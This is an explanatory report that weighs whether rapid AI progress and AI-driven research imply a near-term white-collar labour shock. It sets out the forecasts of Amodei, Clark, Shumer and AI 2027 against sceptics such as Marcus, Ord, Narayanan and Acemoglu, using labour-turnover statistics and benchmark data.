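# Whether fast AI progress and self-improvement imply a near-term labour shock

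## What is claimed, and the terms needed to judge it

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build artificial intelligence (AI) systems that write text and software, answer questions and carry out tasks on a computer. The systems have improved quickly since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and the companies now use them in their own research. Some forecasters conclude that AI will put large numbers of people out of work within a few years. Others expect technical progress to slow or to stay limited to a few kinds of work. Still others expect employers and workers to adjust gradually, however good the systems become.

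Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reduces the alarmed position to three premises: AI will become able to do most of the tasks in most white-collar professions, employers will prefer it to people, and new jobs will not make up for the lost ones. Quick progress and self-improvement enter as reasons to believe the premise about capability. That part of the argument needs finer division, because the evidence for its steps comes from very different places. Set out in full, the claim is a chain of five links:

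1. AI companies release models more often, and each model is better than the last.
2. Measured capability grows exponentially or faster, which means that it doubles over a fixed number of months, or over a shrinking one.
3. AI does more of the research behind the next model, so growth speeds up.
4. The capability carries over from tests to ordinary paid work.
5. Employers use it to shed labour faster than workers can move to other jobs.

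Any link can be true while the next one is false. If a company splits its one large yearly improvement into six smaller releases, customers see more releases but capability grows no faster. Capability can also grow exponentially for years because companies keep spending more on chips and staff, with AI adding little to the research.

Handing AI research over to AI would not guarantee faster growth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons. Discoveries may get harder to find as the easy ones run out, and the work may stall for lack of something AI cannot supply, such as computing power for experiments. The paper also separates narrow capabilities, which help to improve AI itself, from broad ones, which raise economic output. A system might become very good at making a training program run faster, where a computer can check the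 result, while barely improving at managing a building site. AI research would then accelerate with little effect on the wider economy.

Even if an AI system can do ordinary paid work, that alone does not eliminate office jobs. Someone has to check its output, connect it to old databases and settle who is liable for its mistakes. In medicine or law, a licensing body may forbid it to act alone. Tawil notes that factory owners took more than forty years to redesign their floors around electric power. If employers do cut staff, the workers may find other jobs quickly enough to avoid a crisis.

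Someone who gives each link an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole chain about a one in three chance. The chain describes how fast progress could lead to a near-term shock, but a shock doesn't strictly require every link. Employers could cut many jobs using models that improve at a steady pace, or the ones they already have. AI's part in AI research would then mainly affect when the losses came. So three questions need separate answers: how fast capability grows, whether AI speeds that growth, and whether capability changes employment.

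### Models, compute and measures of capability

A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers repeatedly so that the program predicts text more accurately or does better at assigned tasks. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date, whether or not its maker has released it.

Compute means computing work, and it has three main uses. Training compute produces a model, inference compute runs the finished model, and experimental compute runs the trials researchers use to find out what to put into the next one. A laboratory can have plenty of one kind and too little of another, so a claim that "compute is growing" needs to specify which kind.

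Researchers can also get more out of the same training compute by finding better methods. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability, so it doubles when the compute needed falls by half. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. By 2026, better methods had cut the training time needed to match its accuracy at predicting text by a factor of 700, or about 2.5 per year.

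A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to give different models the same test. The choice of tasks matters a great deal. Tawil describes two benchmarks that imitate paid work. OpenAI's GDPval has tasks from forty-four occupations, which took people seven hours on average, and expert judges compare a model's answers with a professional's. On a subset of 220 tasks, the judges preferred the answers of GPT-5.4, a model of March 2026, or called a tie, 83 percent of the time. Scale AI's Remote Labor Index has freelance projects that would take a person several days. That same month, the best system tested on it, a version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, matched or beat the human standard on 4.17 percent of them. The two results do not contradict each other, because the models and the scoring differ, but a reader who saw only one would get a badly skewed picture.

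Percentage scores also stop being informative once models get nearly everything right. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, therefore uses a time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. For example, if a model completes nearly all the test tasks that take a programmer five minutes, half of those that take an hour and almost none of those that take a full day, its 50% time horizon is one hour. Its 80% horizon is shorter, perhaps fifteen minutes. The model itself may take two minutes or all night to finish a one-hour task. The figure holds only for tasks like those in the test, so a one-hour horizon does not mean that the model can do whatever a person does in an hour.

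A capabilities index combines many benchmarks into one score per model, so models can be compared even if they did not all take the same tests. The main one in this report is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) uses an ECI score of 126 for GPT-4, the OpenAI model of March 2023. The scale has no natural zero, so models can be compared by the difference in their points but not by ratios such as "a quarter more capable". Like any average, a single score can also hide uneven abilities, such as when a model is brilliant at mathematics but poor at keeping a calendar.

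### Exposure, displacement and labour shock

Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses AI for them. Displacement is the loss of a particular job because of AI. Much of the confusion about AI and jobs comes from treating measures of exposure as counts of jobs that people will lose. A labour shock is a wave of job losses or a collapse in hiring across many occupations within about one to three years, too fast for normal job turnover to absorb.

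If AI could speed up 60 percent of the tasks done by an insurer's hundred claims clerks, their exposure is 60 percent, even before the insurer buys any software. If the insurer then buys software and abolishes twenty posts, that counts as twenty displacements, even if twelve of the clerks move to other departments and five find work elsewhere within weeks, leaving three unemployed. There is a labour shock if banks, law firms, software companies and government offices all make similar cuts within two years and none of them is hiring, so the displaced clerks have nowhere to go.

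A shock can also occur with very few displacements. If the insurer dismisses nobody but stops replacing clerks who leave, the school-leaver who would have filled the next vacancy loses that chance, and the loss would not show up in layoff figures.

The best-known exposure figures come from *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 paper by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. They counted a task as exposed if a tool built on a language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) would at least halve the time it takes with no loss of quality. By that measure, 80 percent of American workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19 percent had at least half. Lund and colleagues object that others have since used these numbers as forecasts. The scores measure what one model could do in early 2023, using an American list of occupations that splits each job into separate tasks. They leave out judgement, trust and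 the way one task leads into the next.

The rating method is also shaky. Lund and colleagues report that in a replication by Yin and colleagues, three newer models applied the 2023 rubric and their average exposure scores diverged 3.6-fold. With a spread that wide, exposure scores can help identify occupations to watch, but they can't predict how many jobs will be affected or when.

### How large a shock would have to be

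People leave and lose jobs all the time, so any count of AI layoffs should be compared with normal turnover. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026) divides separations, meaning all departures from a payroll, into quits, layoffs and discharges, and a remainder that includes retirements and transfers. EdexLive's *US job openings remain largely unchanged at 7.7 million in October* reports the Bureau's figure of 5.2 million separations in October 2026, or 3.3 percent of all jobs. Of these, about 3.3 million were quits and 1.6 million were layoffs and discharges. Employers made 5.4 million hires in the same month.

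A company that announces 10,000 job cuts adds well under one percent to a single month's US layoffs. Even a few hundred thousand AI layoffs a month would not amount to a shock if other employers kept hiring at the usual rate. The harm depends on the gap between hires and separations, and a fairly small gap can do a lot of it. In April to June 2009, near the bottom of the worst American recession in decades, employment fell by an average of 516,000 a month, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment during the 2007–2009 recession* (2011). A loss of that size equals about a tenth of the separations in an ordinary month of 2026.

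The 2007–2009 recession is the clearest recent case of a labour shock. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Recession of 2007–2009* (2012) reports unemployment of 5.0 percent in December 2007, 9.5 percent in June 2009 and a peak of 10.0 percent in October 2009. Payrolls fell from 138 million jobs in January 2008 to 129 million in February 2010, a loss of about 6.5 percent. The same proportion of today's payrolls would be roughly 10 million jobs.

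The "China shock", the loss of American factory work to Chinese imports, was much slower. Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and colleagues estimated in 2016 that it eliminated 2.0 to 2.4 million American jobs from 1999 to 2011. That averages at most 200,000 a year, fewer than American employers now lay off in four days. It took too long to count as a labour shock in the sense used here. Yet it did lasting damage because the losses fell heavily on particular places and trades. Tawil cites it among the cases in which displaced workers struggled to find new jobs. So a forecaster who doubts a near-term shock may still expect AI to seriously harm some groups of workers.

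The same distinction applies to bad news from a single industry, because a labour shock would have to reach well beyond one sector, whatever the cause of the layoffs there. NDTV Profit's *US Job Openings Rise To Highest Since 2024, Layoffs Drop* reports that the layoff rate in the information sector, which includes publishing, telecommunications and some software firms, reached 2.7 percent in October 2026, the highest on record outside the start of the pandemic. The same story reports that layoffs across the whole economy were at their lowest in more than two years.

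### Where the argument came from

The idea that AI could speed up its own development is about as old as the field. The statistician I. J. Good gave it its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which imagines a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. The step to better machines follows from the definition, but an explosion also requires that each improvement make the next one easy enough to find. Cunningham and colleagues dispute this premise, pointing to diminishing returns and bottlenecks.

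Good had connected the intelligence explosion with employment even earlier. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that once machines design better machines and take over the problems of science, "it will no longer be necessary for people to work". He meant the end of the need for work altogether, which is different from a few years of hardship for office workers.

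Forecasts made in 2025 applied the idea to particular occupations and gave it dates. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, described AI automating AI research within about two years, with trouble for junior programmers along the way. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned that spring that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Under either forecast, job losses could begin before anyone built Good's machine, which surpasses everyone at everything, because a system that could do most of a junior employee's work at a lower price would be enough.

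## The case for a labour shock within a few years

When Amodei warned about entry-level jobs in an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), he also said that AI could raise overall unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within the same one to five years. Even the low end of that range would match the peak that followed the 2007–2009 recession. He gave no probability for such a rise.

Axios also described how the losses might come about. AI companies keep improving their models while the government says little and most workers take no notice. Then, almost overnight, many employers realise how much they could save. They stop creating jobs, then stop replacing people who leave, and finally hand the work of existing staff to agents, AI systems that carry out whole tasks on their own. In this scenario, hiring would collapse before layoffs rose, so people looking for a first job would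 suffer first.

### How Amodei's warning has changed

In January 2026 Amodei set out his reasoning in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the dangers of AI. He wrote that some people had missed his range of one to five years and thought he meant that jobs were already being lost. He agreed that AI was probably not displacing workers yet. He suspects that what he calls "powerful AI" will arrive in much less than five years. He uses the term for a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks on anything a person could do through a computer. Such a system could do most jobs, including senior ones, but some companies would take years to adopt it, which is partly why his range is so wide.

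By May he sounded more hopeful, and at an Anthropic event in New York he invoked the Jevons paradox. The nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that people burned more coal once steam engines became more efficient, because they found more uses for the cheaper power. Applied to jobs, the idea is that if AI does 90 percent of the work, people spend all their time on the other 10 percent and produce ten times as much. Nobody has to lose a job if customers want ten times as much at the lower price.

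This was less of a change of narrative than Lichtenberg (2026) suggested in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, a report for Fortune. Amodei's January essay used the same arithmetic to describe a middle stage in the mechanisation of farming, which ended with machines doing nearly everything. In May he also added, almost immediately, that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and might therefore cause serious disruption.

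In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei saw "a decent possibility" of significant and enduring job loss, and wrote that this might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". The passage gives no number or date. His 2025 warning was about how many jobs would be lost and how soon, while the June essay is mainly about whether they would come back. These are separate questions, because a sudden loss of jobs may be temporary and a slow one permanent. Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026), published the same month, also distinguishes a temporary shock from a lasting fall in demand for human labour, and says that nobody can yet know which to expect.

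### From automated research to automated offices

Losses on this scale within a few years would require models to improve very quickly, and the people who expect them think much of that speed will come from using AI to do AI research. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, is the most detailed scenario of this kind. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that makes its models good at AI research before anything else. In early 2026, its coding assistants help it find better algorithms 50 percent faster than its staff could alone. By March 2027, it is running 200,000 copies of a system that codes as well as its best engineer, but faster and more cheaply. Progress on algorithms is still only about four times as fast as with human staff, because experiments need compute and someone has to choose which ones to run. Later that year, a new model chooses experiments better than people do, and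 the speed-up reaches about fifty times.

Job losses in the scenario are a by-product of this race. OpenBrain sells smaller, cheaper versions of the models it built for its own research. In late 2026 one of them throws the market for junior programmers into turmoil. By the middle of 2027 companies have almost stopped hiring new programmers, while consultants who can fit AI into a business do very well. Other office jobs follow as the models get better at them. The scenario depends on coding skill leading to research skill, and research skill leading to competence at ordinary office work. The authors have since revised their dates.

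Jack Clark, another co-founder of Anthropic, gave a chance of at least 60 percent that by the end of 2028 there will be an AI system that could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved (*Import AI 455*, an issue of his newsletter, 2026). The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reports that he put the chance at 30 percent for 2027. He did not expect it in 2026. He thought a small model might train its successor first, because the largest models cost far more and take the work of many skilled people.

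Clark argues that AI research is mostly hard slog, in which researchers take a system that works, make it bigger, see what breaks, fix it and repeat. Brilliant new ideas are rare, and he doubts that AI can produce them yet, but he thinks it can do most of the slog. One of his examples is a test in which Anthropic asks each new model to make a small training program run faster. A human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 made it 2.9 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. He also reports that AI systems did worse than human researchers at improving small language models through further training. The best AI systems scored 25 to 28 percent, against 51 percent for the versions trained by humans.

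Clark argues that a system able to run research on its own could also run a business, and he expects "a capital-heavy, human-light economy" in which new companies spend on computers or AI services rather than staff. His 60 percent is not the probability of a labour shock, however. He also expects AI to run into slow parts of the economy, such as drug trials, but he told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that the pace of the technology itself would, if anything, accelerate further.

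Matt Shumer, who runs the small AI company OthersideAI, wrote the version of this argument that reached the most people. In *Something big is happening in AI*, Shumer (2026) compared the moment to February 2020, when a few people were talking about a virus and almost nobody was preparing for it. The post had 65 million views two days after he put it on X, according to the newsletter article *"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole*.

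Shumer linked fast AI progress and self-improvement to a near-term labour shock. He wrote that new models were coming out at shorter intervals, and that each beat the last by a wider margin. He noted that OpenAI had just said its staff used early versions of GPT-5.3 Codex to debug that model's own training. AI had already changed his job, and he told readers that theirs would be next. He thought the technical capability for massive disruption could exist by the end of 2026, though its effects would take longer to spread. Most of this rests on the experience of people who write software, so his argument depends heavily on other office work being similar. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing Matt Shumer got right*, accepted that AI can complete long and complex tasks at record speed, but called his other conclusions irresponsible.

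### Why workers might not recover as they did before

Workers got through earlier waves of automation by moving to new kinds of work. Amodei points out that 90 percent of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago and only a few percent do today, because people moved to factory jobs and later to office jobs. AI automation would turn out differently only if something prevented workers from making a similar move.

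Workers displaced by AI may struggle to find other jobs because AI can replace human thinking in general rather than one particular skill. Junior jobs in finance, consulting and law require much the same abilities. If a machine could do only one of them, graduates would apply for the other two, but if it can do all three, they have to look for very different work. Combine harvesters replaced farmhands but could not do the factory jobs that farmhands moved into, whereas AI could also do many of the new jobs that growth would otherwise create for people.

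This argument holds only if AI is good at nearly everything displaced workers might do instead, including jobs nobody has invented yet. If AI stays bad at some large class of work, they can move into it. Amodei doubts that physical work will stay safe for long, because AI could speed up the development of robots and then control them. He is less sure about work that needs a human touch, but he notes that companies already use AI widely for customer service, and that his sister, during a difficult pregnancy, found Claude's bedside manner better than her doctors'.

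Economists also reply with the principle of comparative advantage. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still employs the secretary, because she can't bill for time she spends typing. Similarly, people would keep some of the work even if AI were better at all of it, as long as AI had more valuable uses. Amodei answers that if AI is thousands of times more productive, the trouble of dealing with a person could outweigh the gain, and that wages might be very low in any case. His answer is strongest if AI is plentiful. While computing power is scarce, it has more valuable uses than bookkeeping, so a bookkeeper keeps her job. Once it is cheap and abundant, she can charge little more than what AI would cost to do the same work.

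Retraining may also take too long. Suppose a claims clerk spends two years learning bookkeeping because AI does it badly today. AI companies look for each model's weak points and train the next model on tasks that expose them, so the weakness may be gone before she qualifies. Amodei gives the example of early image generators, which drew hands with the wrong number of fingers, a flaw many people thought was permanent. The Jevons argument has the same problem, because the last 10 percent of a job protects people only while AI can't do it.

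The argument assumes that capability keeps growing at roughly its recent pace and that more training can fix the faults that matter at work. Even steady progress could outpace retraining if useful new models arrive every few months and a qualification takes years. Amodei grants that speed alone would make the transition more painful but would not stop the labour market from recovering eventually. The speed argument therefore supports a temporary shock, and the case for permanent losses has to rest on the breadth of what AI can do. Amodei also worries that AI may first overtake the people who find it hardest to learn something new, because it seems to improve from mediocre to excellent in one field after another.

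Finally, companies can copy AI. An economy that needs a thousand more accountants has to wait for people to train, but once a model can do the work, its owner can run as many copies as the available computers allow. Amodei expects that the computers used to train a powerful model could then run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed. Employers in every industry could get the new skill in the same week, so many occupations might lose jobs at once.

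A labour shock within a few years requires enough inference compute, at a price below the wages it replaces, and employers who are ready to use AI. Amodei accepts that some companies will take years. But he says that businesses are adopting AI faster than any previous technology, and that startups will either help the slow companies adopt it or take their customers while employing far fewer people. An insurer that never bought AI might then still have to cut jobs because a rival had taken its business.

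A near-term labour shock requires AI that can do many kinds of work and that also improves and spreads quickly. If it improved or spread slowly, people would have decades to adjust, even if it could do many kinds of work. If it spread quickly but could do only one kind of work, the crisis would be limited to a few occupations.

### Whether the forecasters' interests matter

Amodei and Clark helped to found a company that sells AI to employers, and Shumer's company sells an AI writing assistant. A warning that AI will replace half of junior staff is also a claim about how good the product is, and investors will pay more for a company if they believe the warning. Amodei gave his 2025 interview after a day on stage promoting his company's models. He told Axios that critics accuse him of hype, and that they should ask themselves, "Well, what if they're right?" That question is a reason to prepare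 for job losses, but it isn't evidence that they will happen.

Amodei's change of tone in 2026 can feed the same suspicion. Lichtenberg suggests that the May speech was milder either because Amodei had changed his mind on new evidence or because his earlier language had become too damaging while Anthropic was in a lawsuit with the Pentagon and faced difficult regulators. If the second explanation is right, his public statements are a poor guide to what he believes. But if both alarm and reassurance sell AI, commercial interest would explain anything he said, so it tells us little about which statement to trust. He was also warning of lasting job loss again within weeks, and in 2025 he had suggested a tax of perhaps 3 percent on what AI companies earn when people use their models, while noting that it would cost him money.

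People within Anthropic also disagree. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* that Peter McCrory, the company's head of economics, sees no significant effect on the American labour market so far.

Some people who don't work for AI companies also find the argument for a labour shock plausible. Tawil mentions the economist Daniel Susskind, who thinks there might not be enough demand for labour to employ everyone who wants a job. Gina Raimondo, a former US commerce secretary, has called mass unemployment from AI a potential crisis, and the office of Senator Bernie Sanders feared that AI could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years. These views are weaker support for a shock within the next few years, because ten years is a longer period and a politician's concern is not independent evidence about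 how fast models will improve.

Amodei has something to sell, but he can still be right. Outsiders can investigate whether AI can do the new jobs as well as the old ones, and whether employers will adopt it quickly, without trusting him. His interest matters more when he writes that he can feel the pace of progress from inside Anthropic, or that AI is already substantially accelerating the company's research. Readers mostly have to take his word for these claims, so they have good reason to want outside measurements.

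## The case for slower or smaller effects

People who doubt a near-term labour shock do so for different reasons. Some doubt that AI capability will keep growing exponentially, or that gains on tests will carry over to more than a few kinds of ordinary work. Others accept that capability may keep growing quickly but expect organisations to take decades to make use of it, so employers could not cut jobs quickly enough to cause a shock. Still others think that people would find new work quickly enough even if AI took over many of their tasks, because cheaper products sell in larger quantities and customers spend what they save on other things.

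Commentators often combine these positions, though they are hard to reconcile. For example, an AI that is nearly useless at real work will not set off an economic boom.

### Whether capability will slow or stay narrow

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for years that language models learn statistical patterns in text without reliably understanding what the text is about. They fail unpredictably when a case differs from their training data, and they present made-up claims as facts. Tawil quotes him as saying that "most white collar jobs aren't going anywhere that soon", and that people exaggerate even the threat to junior staff. Even a low error rate can limit how much labour a model saves an employer. If a model gets 99 of 100 insurance claims right and nobody knows which one is wrong, a clerk still has to check all 100.

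Marcus's forecasts have a mixed record. In March 2022 he published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, and ChatGPT came out eight months later. That December he predicted that GPT-4 would still make things up, which even newer models do. He also predicted that nobody could reliably connect its output to databases or other programs, but this held for only a few months, and AI agents now do most of their work through such connections. He had also offered Elon Musk a bet on what AI would still be unable to do in 2029, including cooking competently in an unfamiliar kitchen and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description. His prediction about cooking looks safe for now, but the one about code looks much less safe.

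Marcus replies that today's systems work better because engineers added the kind of tool he had called for, such as programs that follow exact rules. He may well be right, but the effect on a clerk who loses her job is the same whether a pure language model or a hybrid replaces her.

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for years, thinks that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence because text contains too little about the physical world. In a January 2022 interview, he said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. By 2023, OpenAI's models were correctly answering what happens to the object.

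LeCun also argued that a language model's errors compound because it writes one small piece of text at a time. If each step has a probability *e* of going irrecoverably wrong, an answer of *n* steps is right with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. At an error rate of 1 percent, a hundred-step answer is right 37 percent of the time and a thousand-step answer almost never. The formula assumes that the model can't correct a mistake, but newer models often do. His broader claim, that human-level intelligence needs a different design, remains open.

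In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord found a similar pattern in METR's data on time horizons, which roughly fitted a constant chance of failure for each minute of a task's length. On that pattern, a model with a 50% time horizon of eight hours has an 80% horizon of about two and a half hours and a 99% horizon of seven minutes. An employer who needs near-certainty could therefore rely on the model only for tasks far shorter than its 50% horizon. But the chance of failure per minute has fallen with each generation of models, and each halving doubles all three horizons.

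Ord's main doubt is about the returns to compute. On the curve OpenAI researchers published in 2020, a model's prediction error falls with the 0.05th power of training compute, so halving the error takes about a million times as much compute. Companies later got large gains from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to right answers. Ord argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that these gains required little extra compute only because companies had been using so little for reinforcement learning. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds 9 percent to total training compute if it starts at 1 percent of the total, but multiplies the total by 5.5 if it starts at half.

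Companies can also let a finished model work longer on each question, but then they pay for the extra compute every time someone uses it, which makes it harder for AI to undercut wages.

Ord's argument concerns what happens once compute can no longer be increased cheaply, so it is consistent with rapid progress up to now. Progress could still continue after that point, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed and small falls in prediction error have accompanied large gains in usefulness.

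People who expect a shock can point out that the sceptics' examples go out of date quickly. In April 2026 Tawil cited ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, as one sign that AI's success at coding might be an exception. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that the best frontier model scored 0.5 percent when the test was released in March. In September the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7 percent under the foundation's standard conditions.

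Other limits have lasted longer. Tawil reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks models "generalize dramatically worse than people". The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel stresses that a human assistant learns from almost every correction, while a model does not change in response to its user's feedback. If that continues, AI may have broad knowledge but remain unable to learn how a particular office works.

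### Whether institutions will absorb AI slowly

In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI "normal" because they think it resembles electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades. They distinguish between invention, application and diffusion. In an example from Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool that uses it is an application, and diffusion happens as law firms adopt the tool in large numbers. Different factors limit the speed of each step, and a better model mainly speeds up invention.

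In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) further divided diffusion into early adoption and the restructuring of work. He expects the restructuring to take decades and thinks it has hardly begun, even among programmers.

His model for this is the forty-year redesign of factories for electric power. Owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts and belts, and they gained little. The large gains came once they realised that electricity could deliver power wherever they needed it, so they could arrange the machines around the product. They also had to change how they trained, hired and dismissed workers.

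A good invention can take decades to benefit consumers. Daron Acemoglu, the economist who shared the 2024 Nobel prize, gives the example of speech recognition in a July 2026 essay, which Huxiu presents in Chinese as *诺贝尔奖得主：如果我们开发得当，AI 不会威胁我们的工作机会* (2026). Dragon NaturallySpeaking reached 95 percent accuracy in 1997, but consumers got almost nothing from it for two decades because of company takeovers, a poor choice of market and incompatible software.

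On this view, news about capability is weak evidence about jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted slow effects even if models kept improving rapidly. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they write that readers who warmed to their thesis after the disappointing release of GPT-5 had misunderstood it. They also complain that people confuse deployment with diffusion. A company can give hundreds of millions of users a new feature overnight, but almost a year after "thinking" models were added to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent of users chose them on a given day.

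Reliability is one reason for the gap. An AI agent that scores 70 percent on a test might always succeed at 70 percent of the tasks, so an employer can hand those over and keep the rest. Or it might fail at any task three times in ten, so someone has to watch everything it does. Narayanan says that none of the agent benchmarks his team examined distinguished between these cases. When the team measured reliability separately, they found it had risen by only five or ten percentage points over about two years, while accuracy rose sharply.

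He also argues that AI speeds up only part of most jobs. Software work includes deciding what to build, writing the code, testing it, fitting it into the customer's systems and taking responsibility for it. He estimates that writing the code is perhaps a third of the work. If AI did that third instantly, the job would still take two-thirds as long as before, so output per engineer would rise by half rather than tenfold.

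Narayanan takes self-improving AI seriously but doubts that it would put people out of work by itself. He expects it to make models faster and cheaper, improvements a computer can check, before it makes them creative. Even with a brilliant model, clinical trials of a new drug would still take ten to fifteen years.

That example applies less to office workers, because an insurer needs no clinical trial to let software handle claims. Long before a company has worked out how to reorganise a department, it can stop replacing the clerks who leave. The electrification of factories shows that the full benefits of a technology arrive slowly, but a crude early version could still cause job losses.

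The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the group behind *AI 2027*, disputes the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that today's models need a lot of tedious work before a company can use them. A system that could join the company chat, read the files and learn the job like a new colleague would need much less. It might also do much of the reorganising needed to make use of it, which an electric motor could not do for a factory. Companies might therefore adopt AI slowly for years and then very quickly. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens makes the related objection that gradual early effects do not prove that AI will continue to behave like earlier technologies.

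Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote to their guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. They had also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), found AI nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Giving to charity is not quite acting against one's own interests, but the result makes the prediction look weaker. It does not affect their argument about slow organisations.

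### Whether demand for labour will adjust

Suppose companies do adopt AI quickly, and it halves the labour needed to translate a document. If labour is the only cost and competition makes companies pass the whole saving on to customers, the price also halves. Whether translators lose work then depends on how many more documents customers want translated. Economists measure this by the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. The table assumes that the elasticity stays the same as the price falls.

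| Elasticity of demand | Documents translated | Hours of human work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | up 41% | down 29% |
| 1 | up 100% | unchanged |
| 1.5 | up 183% | up 41% |

The real figure differs between industries. Tawil mentions farming, where output per worker rose so much faster than demand that employment collapsed. He also quotes the economist David Autor, who thinks demand for healthcare, education and computer code "appears almost limitless". Narayanan notes that employment of human translators has stayed roughly stable although AI translation came close to human quality nearly a decade ago, and that there are more radiologists now than when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted their disappearance. He also cites bank tellers. Cash machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and hired more tellers, but teller jobs fell once customers moved to online banking.

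People may also find work elsewhere. If customers pay less for legal advice, they have more to spend on restaurants, building work or therapy. Within a company, the tasks that AI can't do become more valuable, because they now limit how much the company can produce. New tasks also appear. Tawil cites a study of Finnish firms that bought advanced industrial machines between 1994 and 2018. The firms increased employment by 23 percent, because they used the machines to make new products rather than replace people.

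Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip-maker Nvidia, told CNN in 2025 that productivity gains lead to job losses only if the world runs out of ideas. He distinguishes the purpose of a job from its tasks. A radiologist's purpose, for example, is to diagnose disease, and studying scans is one way of doing it. He also expects building data centres to employ many electricians and plumbers. The investor Marc Andreessen goes further, writing that "technology doesn't destroy jobs and never will". In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he argued that people who fear mass unemployment assume there is a fixed amount of work to divide between humans and machines. Both men profit when companies buy AI, as does Amodei, who predicts the opposite.

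Acemoglu's theory includes the same forces but doesn't assume that they prevail. It treats production as a set of tasks, some done by people and some by machines. Automation shifts tasks from people to machines, which lowers demand for labour. It also cuts costs, which raises spending and restores some of that demand, and new tasks for people restore more. Employment holds up only if these gains are large enough. They fall short in Tawil's hypothetical supermarket, which replaces four cashiers with four checkout kiosks and one supervisor. Groceries become only slightly cheaper, so shoppers buy about as much as before, and the store has three fewer jobs.

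The same theory yields an estimate of how much AI adds to productivity:

**productivity gain ≈ share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks**

Acemoglu estimated AI's effect on productivity in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025). He took about 20 percent of tasks as exposed to AI and assumed that companies could profitably automate 23 percent of those within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. Experiments suggested that AI saves 27 percent of labour costs. Since labour is a little over half the cost of the tasks, their total cost falls by about 14.4 percent. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 14.4 percent gives a productivity gain of about 0.66 percent over the whole decade.

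The inputs are easier to dispute than the multiplication. If AI affected half of all tasks and halved their cost, the gain would be 25 percent, or about 2.3 percent a year. The 27 percent saving came from experiments with language models from around 2023. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* also objects that Acemoglu dismisses AI's effect on scientific research in a single sentence, though faster research could matter more than everything he counts.

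AI can also eliminate jobs even if it raises productivity only slightly. If it does a clerk's work for 2 percent less than her salary, her employer has a reason to replace her, but the economy gains almost nothing. Acemoglu has warned about this sort of automation.

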